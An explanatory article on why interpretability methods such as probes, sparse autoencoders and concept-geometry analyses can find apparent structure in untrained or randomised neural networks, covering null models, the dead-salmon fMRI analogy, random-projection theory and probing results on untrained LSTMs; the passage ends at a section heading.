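# Interpretable-looking structure in random and untrained neural networks

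## What an untrained network is and why researchers test their methods on one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are still random and it has learned nothing from data. Researchers use untrained networks as a control when they test methods for finding out what networks have learned, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. If a method appears to find grammar, concepts or an algorithm in an untrained network, then getting the same result from a trained network is not enough to show that the network learned them.

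Such methods exist because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers then have to work out from the numbers what it learned.

### Weights, layers and training

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of weights called biases, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming vector, *W* and *b* hold the weights, *f* is the nonlinear function, and *h* is the outgoing vector. The numbers in *h* are the layer's activations, which change with every input, while the weights change only during training.

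Language models first have to convert text into numbers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small network of the kind just described, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, so the original embedding stays in the sum even when all the blocks have random weights. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

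The starting weights have to differ because neurons that start out identical would all learn the same feature. Developers therefore draw them at random, usually from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero. One common rule gives each weight a variance of 1/*n* in a layer with *n* inputs, which keeps the activations roughly the same size from one layer to the next. So an untrained network already has a designed architecture and a carefully chosen weight scale, and both affect its output.

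Training then proceeds in small steps. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then shifts a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training usually updates the embedding table too. The table starts random, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Over many thousands of steps, the weights develop patterns they did not have at the start, and their overall size often changes.

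### What the methods look for

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. For example, a researcher feeds sentences to the network, records the activations, and trains the probe to predict the tense of the main verb, while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the researcher concludes that the layer encodes tense. According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in model activations.

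A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. SAEs are based on the idea of superposition, which is that a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions, so long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a single concept that a person or another language model can name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave their autoencoders 64 latents for every dimension of the layer and let 32 be active at a time. A layer of 768 activations would therefore have 49,152 latents.

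A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out a given behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by switching off a component, or replacing its activations with those from another input, and observing how the output changes. Claiming to have found a circuit is more ambitious than making either of the other two claims, because it concerns how the network arrives at its answer.

Probes and autoencoders are trained even when the network under study is not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, notes that running an SAE on a random transformer removes the transformer's training but not the SAE's.

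### The dead salmon

The best-known control of this sort comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. In a conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported scanning one dead salmon, about 18 inches long. They had bought it at a fish market an hour earlier, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. During the scan, they showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest.

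For each voxel, standard software compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest and computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the photographs had no effect. The researchers counted a voxel as active if its p-value fell below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met both criteria, and several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity.

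The threshold of 0.001 is strict for one test, but the software had run 8,064 tests. Noise alone would push about eight voxels past the threshold on average, before any rule about clusters, and in a full volume of 130,000 voxels about 130 would pass. Neighbouring voxels are also not independent. The scanner signal is spatially smooth and preprocessing blurs it further, so false positives tend to sit next to each other and look like a brain region. Bennett and colleagues, who published a fuller account under the same title in 2010, cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum cluster of ten voxels produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time.

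They then repeated the analysis with two corrections for multiple comparisons. One controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The simplest way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it here from 0.05 to about 0.000006. The researchers used a less strict method that accounts for the smoothness of the signal. The other correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. No voxel passed under either correction with the rate set at 5% or at 25%.

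Most fMRI studies already corrected for multiple comparisons, including 193 of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008. The salmon study was meant to persuade the remaining researchers to do the same. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, found that people keep citing it as proof that fMRI is unreliable. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead fish and again found active voxels before correction and none after. A false positive on a dead fish discredits one way of analysing scans, but it does not show that scans of living people contain no signal. Similarly, a result on an untrained network can discredit a method without showing that trained networks contain nothing for it to find.

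### The same test for a neural network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea directly to AI interpretability. A "dead salmon", in its narrow sense, is a case where someone runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. The paper's small demonstration uses BERT, a widely studied language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations in each layer, and checked whether the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe on the same activations also classified the reviews with more than trivial accuracy.

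The paper treats this as an easy case, because the individual correlations are weak and should vanish under a correction like the one that removed the salmon's apparent brain activity. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Correction does not help there, because a random network's activations are not noise, as the salmon's voxels were. The network computes a fixed function of its input, so the same sentence always produces the same activations and a different sentence generally produces different ones. The activations therefore carry information about the sentence. Detecting that information with a probe is not a statistical error, and more data would only make the finding firmer.

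Researchers can go wrong when they infer that a network computes something because a probe can decode it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it. The remedy is to compare the trained network with a null model (a system that lacks the learned mechanism, analysed by the same method) rather than with guessing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, concluded from earlier work that random features hold a significant amount of decodable information, and that scores on learned features should be compared with that baseline. Researchers had by then also randomised weights to test saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. With enough random copies of a network, researchers can make the comparison a formal statistical test.

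### Kinds of null model

Researchers can build a null model in several ways, and each removes something different. The most literal is to use the network's own initial weights, which someone must have saved. *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite of language models released for research with checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every thousand steps.

A network at step 0, before any training, is an imperfect control because it may differ from the trained one in scale as well as in what it has learned. Training can change the overall size of the weights, which affects how fast activations grow along the residual stream. Heap and colleagues therefore also made re-randomised networks by replacing every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. On several measures these resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 network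 did, and the researchers suspect this is because the scale matches. A re-randomised network still keeps some information from training, the mean and variance of each matrix.

In another variant, researchers re-randomised the blocks but kept the trained embeddings and unembedding. Trained embeddings already group related words, so this control separates their contribution from that of the blocks. A narrower version re-initialises a single block and leaves the rest of the network trained, so any change in the result comes from re-initialising that block.

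Heap and colleagues' most destructive control keeps the trained weights after the embedding table but gives each token a new vector of Gaussian noise every time it occurs. Two occurrences of the same word then have nothing in common, so the input carries no information about the text. The researchers expected descriptions of SAE latents to score at chance in this condition, which makes it a check that scores fall to chance when they should.

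Researchers shuffle labels to test the probe. A flexible classifier can learn arbitrary associations, so its accuracy can reflect its own capacity as well as the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Hewitt and Liang with making this confusion explicit and introducing control tasks with randomised labels. A shuffled-label control cannot show whether training mattered, because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

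| Null model | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original initial weights | Everything training produced, including the final scale of the weights | Architecture, input text, starting scale |
| Re-randomised weights, embeddings included | All learned patterns within the weight matrices | Architecture, input text, mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised weights, trained embeddings kept | Learned patterns in the blocks | Trained embeddings and unembedding; mean and variance of the other matrices |
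| One block re-initialised | Whatever that block learned | All other trained weights |
| Fresh noise for each token's embedding | The link between a token and its vector | Trained weights after the embedding table |
| Shuffled labels | The link between an input and the property | The trained network, its activations and the frequency of each label |

### Present, learned and used

Three claims about information in a network's activations are easy to confuse: that it is present, meaning some method can read it out; that training put it there; and that the network uses it, meaning the network's output depends on it. Good probe accuracy supports only the first claim.

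Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, separated these in an experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They selected about 70,000 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Then they trained probes to tell past from present on separate sentences, using different target verbs for training and testing so that the probes could not rely on memorising words. For one typical encoder, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when the encoder had been trained on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on the ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

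Tense was therefore present in the encoders even though it did not help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues also trained the encoders on the full dataset with random starting values in place of the pretrained word embeddings. Probe accuracy for tense fell from between 75% and 84% to between 60% and 63% across all four encoders. Much of the information had come from the embeddings' earlier training on a different task. A claim that a network learned something should therefore specify which training is meant, and the null model has to match that claim. A control that keeps the trained embeddings will not count the information they supply as learned.

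The experiment gives slightly less direct evidence about whether the encoders use tense. It shows that tense was not useful for the task, but an encoder might still respond to it. A direct test would alter the tense information in the activations and check whether the answers change. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't settle the question either, because a network can use features that training did not produce. For example, if a researcher freezes a stack of random layers and trains only a linear output layer on top, every correct answer that depends on the input depends on random features.

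## Why random layers preserve information that a linear classifier can read

Information almost always survives a random layer, but whether a linear classifier can recover it from a reasonable number of examples depends on the width of the layer, the depth of the network and the kind of property being classified. Most of the theory is older than modern language models, and it gives fairly definite numbers.

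### Distinct inputs stay distinct

An injective function never sends two different inputs to the same output. In principle, someone who knows the function can work backwards from the output, so the output contains all the information in the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into an argument about probes. They measured how much a representation *R* reveals about a property *T*, such as a word's part of speech, by the mutual information between them:

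*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *R*. Applying a function to *R* can never increase its information about *T*, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. A network computes its activations from a sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about *T* than the sentence does. If the network is injective, the sentence is also a function of the activations, so it cannot contain more information about *T* than they do, and the two amounts must be equal.

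The argument assumes that no two sentences produce the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would coincide with probability zero. Nothing here depends on training, so the argument covers untrained networks too. (The same assumption does a lot of work in later arguments about circuits.)

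The assumption is very likely to hold even with ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so discards its size. If a random unit is active for either of two different inputs, it almost surely gives them different values, so the inputs can only collide if every unit is zero for both. A unit with symmetric random weights is zero for a given input half the time, so in a layer of 768 units the probability of a collision is at most 2⁻⁷⁶⁸. In practice, rounding is more likely to break the assumption, because it can merge activations that are extremely close. Pimentel and colleagues set rounding aside.

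Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that the theorem is a poor guide to what actual probes recover. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as any fixed vector for that word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes recovered no more from BERT than from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores context. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" but do not attempt a definition themselves. Encrypted text is an extreme case, since it contains the whole message but no linear classifier could read it.

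### Random projections roughly keep distances

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. It succeeds when a hyperplane, or flat boundary, separates the two classes. This depends on the geometry of the activations, which a random linear layer mostly preserves.

If a matrix *P* has *k* rows of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/*k*, then for two inputs *u* and *v*, each coordinate of *P*(*u* − *v*) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ‖*u* − *v*‖²/*k*. The squares of the *k* coordinates therefore add up, on average, to the original squared distance. Individual squares vary a lot, but their sum has a relative standard deviation of only √(2/*k*), or about 5% when *k* is 768.

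The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from one pair of points to all pairs at once. For any *N* points and any ε between 0 and 1, if

*k* ≥ 4 ln *N* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then some linear map into *k* dimensions keeps every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε. The proof bounds the probability that a random projection distorts one pair by more than ε, then adds up these probabilities over all pairs. For 10,000 points and a distortion of 20%, the numerator is 36.84 and the denominator 0.01733, so 2,126 dimensions are enough. That covers almost 50 million pairs. Since the 20% applies to squared distances, the distances themselves change by at most about 11%.

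At this width, the proof only guarantees that a suitable projection exists. With about 2,660 dimensions, it guarantees that a random projection works with 99% probability. The formula does not depend on the dimension of the original space. For a layer of 768 units and the same 10,000 points, it gives a worst-case distortion of about 35%, although most pairs are distorted much less.

Random projections also roughly preserve dot products, which linear classifiers use to separate classes. For unit vectors, the typical error is around 1/√*k* for output width *k*, or 0.036 at width 768. If a direction *w* separates two classes in the input, then the projected direction *Pw* separates them in the output, except for points that were already close to the boundary. A property that is easy to read from the input embeddings therefore stays easy to read. However, making a property linearly readable when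 it wasn't before takes a nonlinearity, because a linear classifier on *Px* is also a linear classifier on *x*.

### Cover's count of separable labellings

With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can fit labels that mean nothing. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways of giving *N* points two labels such that a hyperplane through the origin separates them. The points have to be in general position, which means that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. Points drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian almost surely meet this condition. The number of separable labellings is

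*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × Σ (*N* − 1 choose *k*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *d* − 1.

Several mathematicians proved versions of this formula before Cover, but it is now called Cover's theorem. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the first *N* points gives two labellings of *N* + 1 points if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny tilt can put that point on either side. Otherwise it gives one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) of the old labellings count twice. Therefore *C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1), and repeating the step produces the sum.

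When *N* is no larger than *d*, the formula gives 2ᴺ, the total number of labellings, so a hyperplane can separate every one of them. When *N* = 2*d*, it gives exactly half that number. A probe on 768 activations can therefore fit any labels on 768 examples, and half of all possible labellings of 1,536 examples. The separable fraction falls sharply around that point, from more than 99.9% of labellings for 1,400 examples to about 0.003% for 1,700.

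Cover also showed that the same count holds when a fixed function, such as a random nonlinear layer, turns each input into *d* measurements, provided the results are in general position. For example, if the four corners of a square are labelled so that opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ, no straight line separates the two classes. With two coordinates and an adjustable threshold, *d* is 3 and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two are this labelling and its reverse. Adding the product of the coordinates as a measurement raises *d* to 4 and makes all 16 separable. Widening a random layer likewise raises *d* and makes more labellings separable, but on a larger scale.

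All of this concerns only the examples used to train the probe. Cover also asked when those examples determine the class of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels put it in different classes. When the labels are random and *d* is large, Cover's formulas imply that nearly every new point is ambiguous until *N* passes 2*d*. The ambiguous share then falls as *d*/(*N* − *d*), which is one half at *N* = 3*d* and one ninth at *N* = 10*d*, or 7,680 examples for 768 activations. Even when a new point is unambiguous, the predicted class is right only half the time, because the point's actual label is random.

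Real labels are different because patterns of one category may bunch together, which Cover noted but left out of his analysis. A probe that predicts the labels of new inputs has picked up some such regularity, but it may be a trivial one. If the same words appear in the training and test sets, a probe can score well by memorising a label for each word. Pimentel and colleagues point out that when researchers give each word an arbitrary label as a control, the best possible probe only memorises the labels.

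### Random features and the kernel of a layer

The theory of kernels describes which regularities a linear readout can detect. A kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) measures the similarity between two inputs. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples, *f*(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*), and learns the coefficients *c*ᵢ during training. Such methods can learn complicated functions, but they are slow on large datasets because they compare so many pairs of examples.

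Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the comparisons with random measurements. Draw a random vector ω and compute two features for each input, cos(ω·*x*) and sin(ω·*x*). For two inputs, the dot product of these pairs is

cos(ω·*x*) cos(ω·*y*) + sin(ω·*x*) sin(ω·*y*) = cos(ω·(*x* − *y*)).

If ω comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected value of the right-hand side is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2), a widely used similarity measure called the Gaussian kernel. The average over *D* random vectors differs from this value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−*D*ε²/2). With 1,000 random vectors, the chance of an error above 0.1 is below 1.4%. A linear model trained on these features therefore behaves almost like the kernel method.

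On a classification dataset with 32,000 examples, a linear model on 500 random features had a 14.9% error rate after 9 seconds of training, while an exact kernel method had a 15.1% error rate after 7 minutes. But the choice of random function matters. On a dataset of forest types with 522,000 examples, 5,000 random sinusoids had an 11.6% error rate, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Random features that record where an input falls in a randomly shifted grid also reached 2.2%. According to *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), a survey, people often use more random features than the input has dimensions but far fewer than they have examples.

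A random network layer works in the same way. For a layer with activation function σ and Gaussian weights, the average of σ(*w*·*x*)σ(*w*·*y*) over the units approaches a fixed function of *x* and *y* as the layer gets wider, whichever weights the random draw produced. That function is the layer's kernel. For ReLU and inputs of equal length, it depends only on the cosine ρ of the angle between them. Scaled so that identical inputs score 1, it is

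κ(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π = 0.318 + 0.5ρ + 0.159ρ² + …

The coefficients add up to 1, and the terms beyond ρ² together account for only 0.023 of that. The first power of ρ corresponds to weighted sums of the input coordinates, ρ² to products of two coordinates, and higher powers to more complicated interactions. So a linear readout on one random ReLU layer learns weighted sums most easily, pairwise products less easily, and anything more complicated only with a great deal of data.

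### Similarity after many random layers

In a deep random network, each layer applies its kernel to the similarities that come out of the layer before. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out where this process ends for any activation function. They were looking for networks that behave like random functions, in order to test a conjecture about how far anyone can explain what a network does. They scaled the weights so that the activations keep the same size from layer to layer. Under that scaling, the correlation ρ between two inputs becomes

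𝒞(ρ) = Σ *p*ₙρⁿ

at the next layer, where the *p*ₙ are non-negative and add up to 1. The constant term *p*₀ is the squared mean of the activation function divided by its mean square, both for a standard Gaussian input. ReLU has a positive mean because its output is never negative, so *p*₀ is 1/π, or 0.318. Even two unrelated inputs look somewhat similar after one layer, and the similarity accumulates until every pair has a correlation near 1.

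If the activation function is nonlinear and has zero mean, *p*₀ is 0 and the correlation shrinks towards 0 instead. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the outputs of very wide random networks become nearly independent exactly when the activation meets this condition. Tanh meets it, and so does ReLU with 1/√(2π) subtracted from its output. Applying the ReLU formula repeatedly gives the following correlations for very wide networks.

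| Activation function | Correlation at input | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ReLU | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

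Both kinds of network gradually erase the difference between related and unrelated inputs. If one pair of inputs has correlation 0.50 and another has correlation 0, the gap between their correlations shrinks from 0.50 to 0.03 after ten ReLU layers and to 0.05 after ten shifted layers. Near-duplicates still stand out in the ReLU network, but in the shifted network they also become less similar.

"Nearly independent" here means that, over the random draw of the weights, knowing the output for one input helps very little in predicting the output for another. Once the weights are fixed, each input still has its own output, so the information is still there. But the network resembles a table that assigns an unrelated random code to every input. A probe can memorise these codes, but what it learns from one input does not help it classify a similar one.

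These results apply to plain stacks of layers. For most activation functions, the proof of independence requires a width that grows exponentially with depth, and real networks are much narrower. In transformers, the residual stream carries the original embedding forward, so similarities should fade more slowly than in the table.

### Concept geometry in random vectors

High-dimensional geometry can also produce patterns that look meaningful. The dot product of two random unit vectors in *n* dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, the standard deviation is 0.022, so two random vectors are typically within about 1.3 degrees of perpendicular.

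Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that Gemma-2B represents hierarchies of concepts with perpendicular vectors. They started with the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each of 256,000 tokens, and whitened it by shifting and rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, using the words in each category. Their theory predicts that the vector for *animal* is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for *mammal* and *animal*, so that pushing the output towards animals doesn't change the balance between mammals and other animals. The measured cosines were close to zero, as predicted. Sibling categories such as *mammal*, *bird* and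 *fish* formed the corners of a polytope, the general term for shapes like triangles and pyramids.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on cases where the pattern should not appear. The vectors for *joy* and *sadness* showed the same right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated objects each also gave right angles and polytopes. The animal categories still gave both after the researchers replaced the unembedding matrix with random numbers.

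The polytopes are easy to explain, since three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and the same goes for larger sets in higher dimensions. The right angles come from averaging. Suppose that all the word vectors are perpendicular to one another and have squared length *L*. The average of 100 animal words then has squared length *L*/100. The average of the 40 mammals among them has a dot product of *L*/100 with the animal average, whichever 40 words they are. The difference between the two averages therefore has a dot product of zero with the animal average, so any sublist of any list produces the right angle. Park and colleagues derive this in an appendix. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a longer write-up of the follow-up, includes a toy example that adds the word vectors instead of averaging them. One of the claimed right angles then fails, but it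 holds if the vectors are averaged.

Park and colleagues also ran controls, some more informative than others. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category and found cosines far from zero. They took this as evidence that the right angles were not a by-product of high dimensions. But random vectors would also give cosines far from zero, because if *a* and *b* are unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between *a* − *b* and *b* is −0.71.

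Park and colleagues' other controls are more informative. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the right angles remained, as expected from the averaging argument. They then estimated each category's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so that a word in the mammal sample might be missing from the animal sample. The right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors, with cosines of around −0.2, but remained for the original ones. They also tested the category vectors on words left out of the estimate. The projections of these words onto their category's vector were close to the predicted value of 1 with the original matrix and close to 0 with the shuffled one.

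Golechha and colleagues are correct that the right angles and polytopes computed from complete word lists are not evidence of learning. But their abstract goes too far in calling the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", because in the tests on held-out words, the trained vectors have something in common that shuffled vectors lack. This may come from fairly simple statistics. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to which words tend to occur together.

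### What should be readable, and what should not

The theory predicts that a probe can easily read a word's identity from a random layer. Random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so each word has its own direction. For words in its training set, a probe can therefore learn any property that depends on the word alone, such as its most common part of speech. For other words, it should do no better than guessing the most frequent label, because random embeddings don't place similar words near each other. If the control keeps the trained embeddings, the probe should succeed on new words too.

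Nearby words should also be readable, as long as the network mixes positions. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of *m* random unit embeddings in *d* dimensions. Its dot product with the embedding of a word in the sum is about 1, plus noise with a standard deviation of about √(*m*/*d*). With 20 words and 768 dimensions, the noise is 0.16, so the word is easy to detect, but with several hundred words it is not. A plain sum does not depend on word order, so order should be harder to read than which words are present. Information about order has to come from unequal weights on the positions or from the nonlinear parts of the network.

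Properties that depend on combinations of features should be much harder for a linear classifier to read. Whether a verb agrees in number with its subject is like the square above, because neither word gives the answer alone. With 768 input coordinates there are 294,528 pairwise products. If the inputs spread evenly in all directions, learning an arbitrary combination of those products takes on the order of that many random units and training examples. Inputs that vary in only a few directions need far fewer. A linear classifier should be unable in practice to tell whether an even or odd number of twenty binary features are present, although the activations determine the answer completely.

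Depth should make all of this worse, though more slowly in transformers than in plain networks. By Cover's count, a probe on 768 activations needs at least about 1,500 training examples before a perfect fit to their labels is evidence of anything. Accuracy on new examples is better evidence, as long as the test words did not appear in the probe's training set.

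## Probing results on untrained language models

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups ran the same probes on trained and untrained language networks, and the untrained ones often scored almost as well. Most of these networks were LSTMs, the usual choice for language before transformers. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a running vector as it goes. A bidirectional LSTM joins the vectors of two LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards.

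### Ten properties of a sentence

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, designed ten classification tasks to find out what such vectors contain. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, on 100,000 sentences from books. In the tense and number tasks, no word that carried the answer appeared in both the training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising those words.

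They compared encoders trained on tasks such as translation with encoders whose weights were random. Every encoder received the same trained fastText embeddings, so the untrained encoders were random layers on top of learned word vectors. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) on a plain average of the word vectors and on the output of a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling, which summarises a sentence by taking each unit's highest value across all the words.

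| Property | Guessing | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on English–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
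| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| One word replaced by an odd one | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Neither the LSTM nor its training made any real difference to how well a probe could predict tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the most common tense in the sentence, and fastText vectors already encode tense, so a probe can usually predict the answer from their average. Training made it harder to identify which words a sentence contains. It helped most with the arrangement of phrases, adding 10 points, and added about 7 points each for whether the object is singular or plural and for the order of clauses.

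The gain from training also depends on how well the architecture does before training. An untrained convolutional encoder, which combines neighbouring words within small windows, scored 47.5% on top-level phrases, far below the score from averaging word vectors. Training it to translate raised its score by 30 points to 77.6%. This gain was three times the LSTM's, but the LSTM still scored higher after training. A large margin over an untrained network can therefore simply mean that the untrained network did badly, so it helps to report a simpler baseline as well.

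The strangest result came from the odd-word task, in which the researchers had replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences with one that did not fit. The untrained LSTM detected the replacement 73.3% of the time, although its random layers had not learned which words belong together. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the architecture must "encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". The network labelled 83% of the sentences they inspected as altered, and they could not see why.

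A processing error may be a better explanation. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) ran the same task on a random LSTM and got 49.7%, no better than guessing. They also found that earlier code applied max pooling to padding, the zeros added to shorter sentences so that all sentences in a batch have the same length. A maximum that includes zeros cannot be negative, which made padding detectable in a sentence's vector. The code sorted sentences by length before batching, and padding ended up correlated with the labels. In one set of film reviews, the error affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those were positive. On customer reviews, a random LSTM scored 84.0% with the error and 78.7% without it.

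Wieting and Kiela demonstrated the error on sentiment and similar tasks, not on the odd-word task, but Conneau and colleagues' odd-word scores fit the same explanation. Seven of their eight max-pooling LSTMs scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, whatever they had been trained on. The eight LSTMs that used the final vector instead scored between 49.6% and 55.6%. Since the max-pooling scores barely changed with training but were much higher than the final-vector scores, they probably come from the pooling.

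### How much trained sentence encoders add

Wieting and Kiela mainly asked how much a trained encoder gains over a random one. They built three random encoders on top of GloVe, another set of trained word vectors. One multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, one was a random LSTM, and one was an echo state network, a random recurrent network usually scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. Each encoder produced a vector of 4,096 numbers, and they trained only a logistic regression on top of it.

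InferSent, a well-known encoder trained on a large set of hand-labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points across ten standard tasks, including sentiment, question type and paraphrase. SkipThought, another well-known encoder, took about a month to train and scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors.

Part of the random encoders' success comes from their size. A classifier with 4,096 inputs has more weights to adjust than one with 300, and Cover's count shows why that helps it separate classes. Pooling the 300-number GloVe vectors directly gave 81.5% accuracy at classifying question type, and multiplying them by a random matrix first gave 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same dimension.

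They then replaced GloVe with random word vectors, which removed the last trained component below the classifier. Scores fell by an average of 5.4 points. On film-review sentiment, the best random encoder fell from 77.9% to 69.3%, and pooling random 4,096-dimensional word vectors without an encoder gave 72.1%. Only the classifier was trained in these tests, and it learned from the labelled reviews which words go with praise. To support a claim that a network represents sentiment, a probe has to score higher than this kind of word counting.

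### Tagging words with untrained LSTMs

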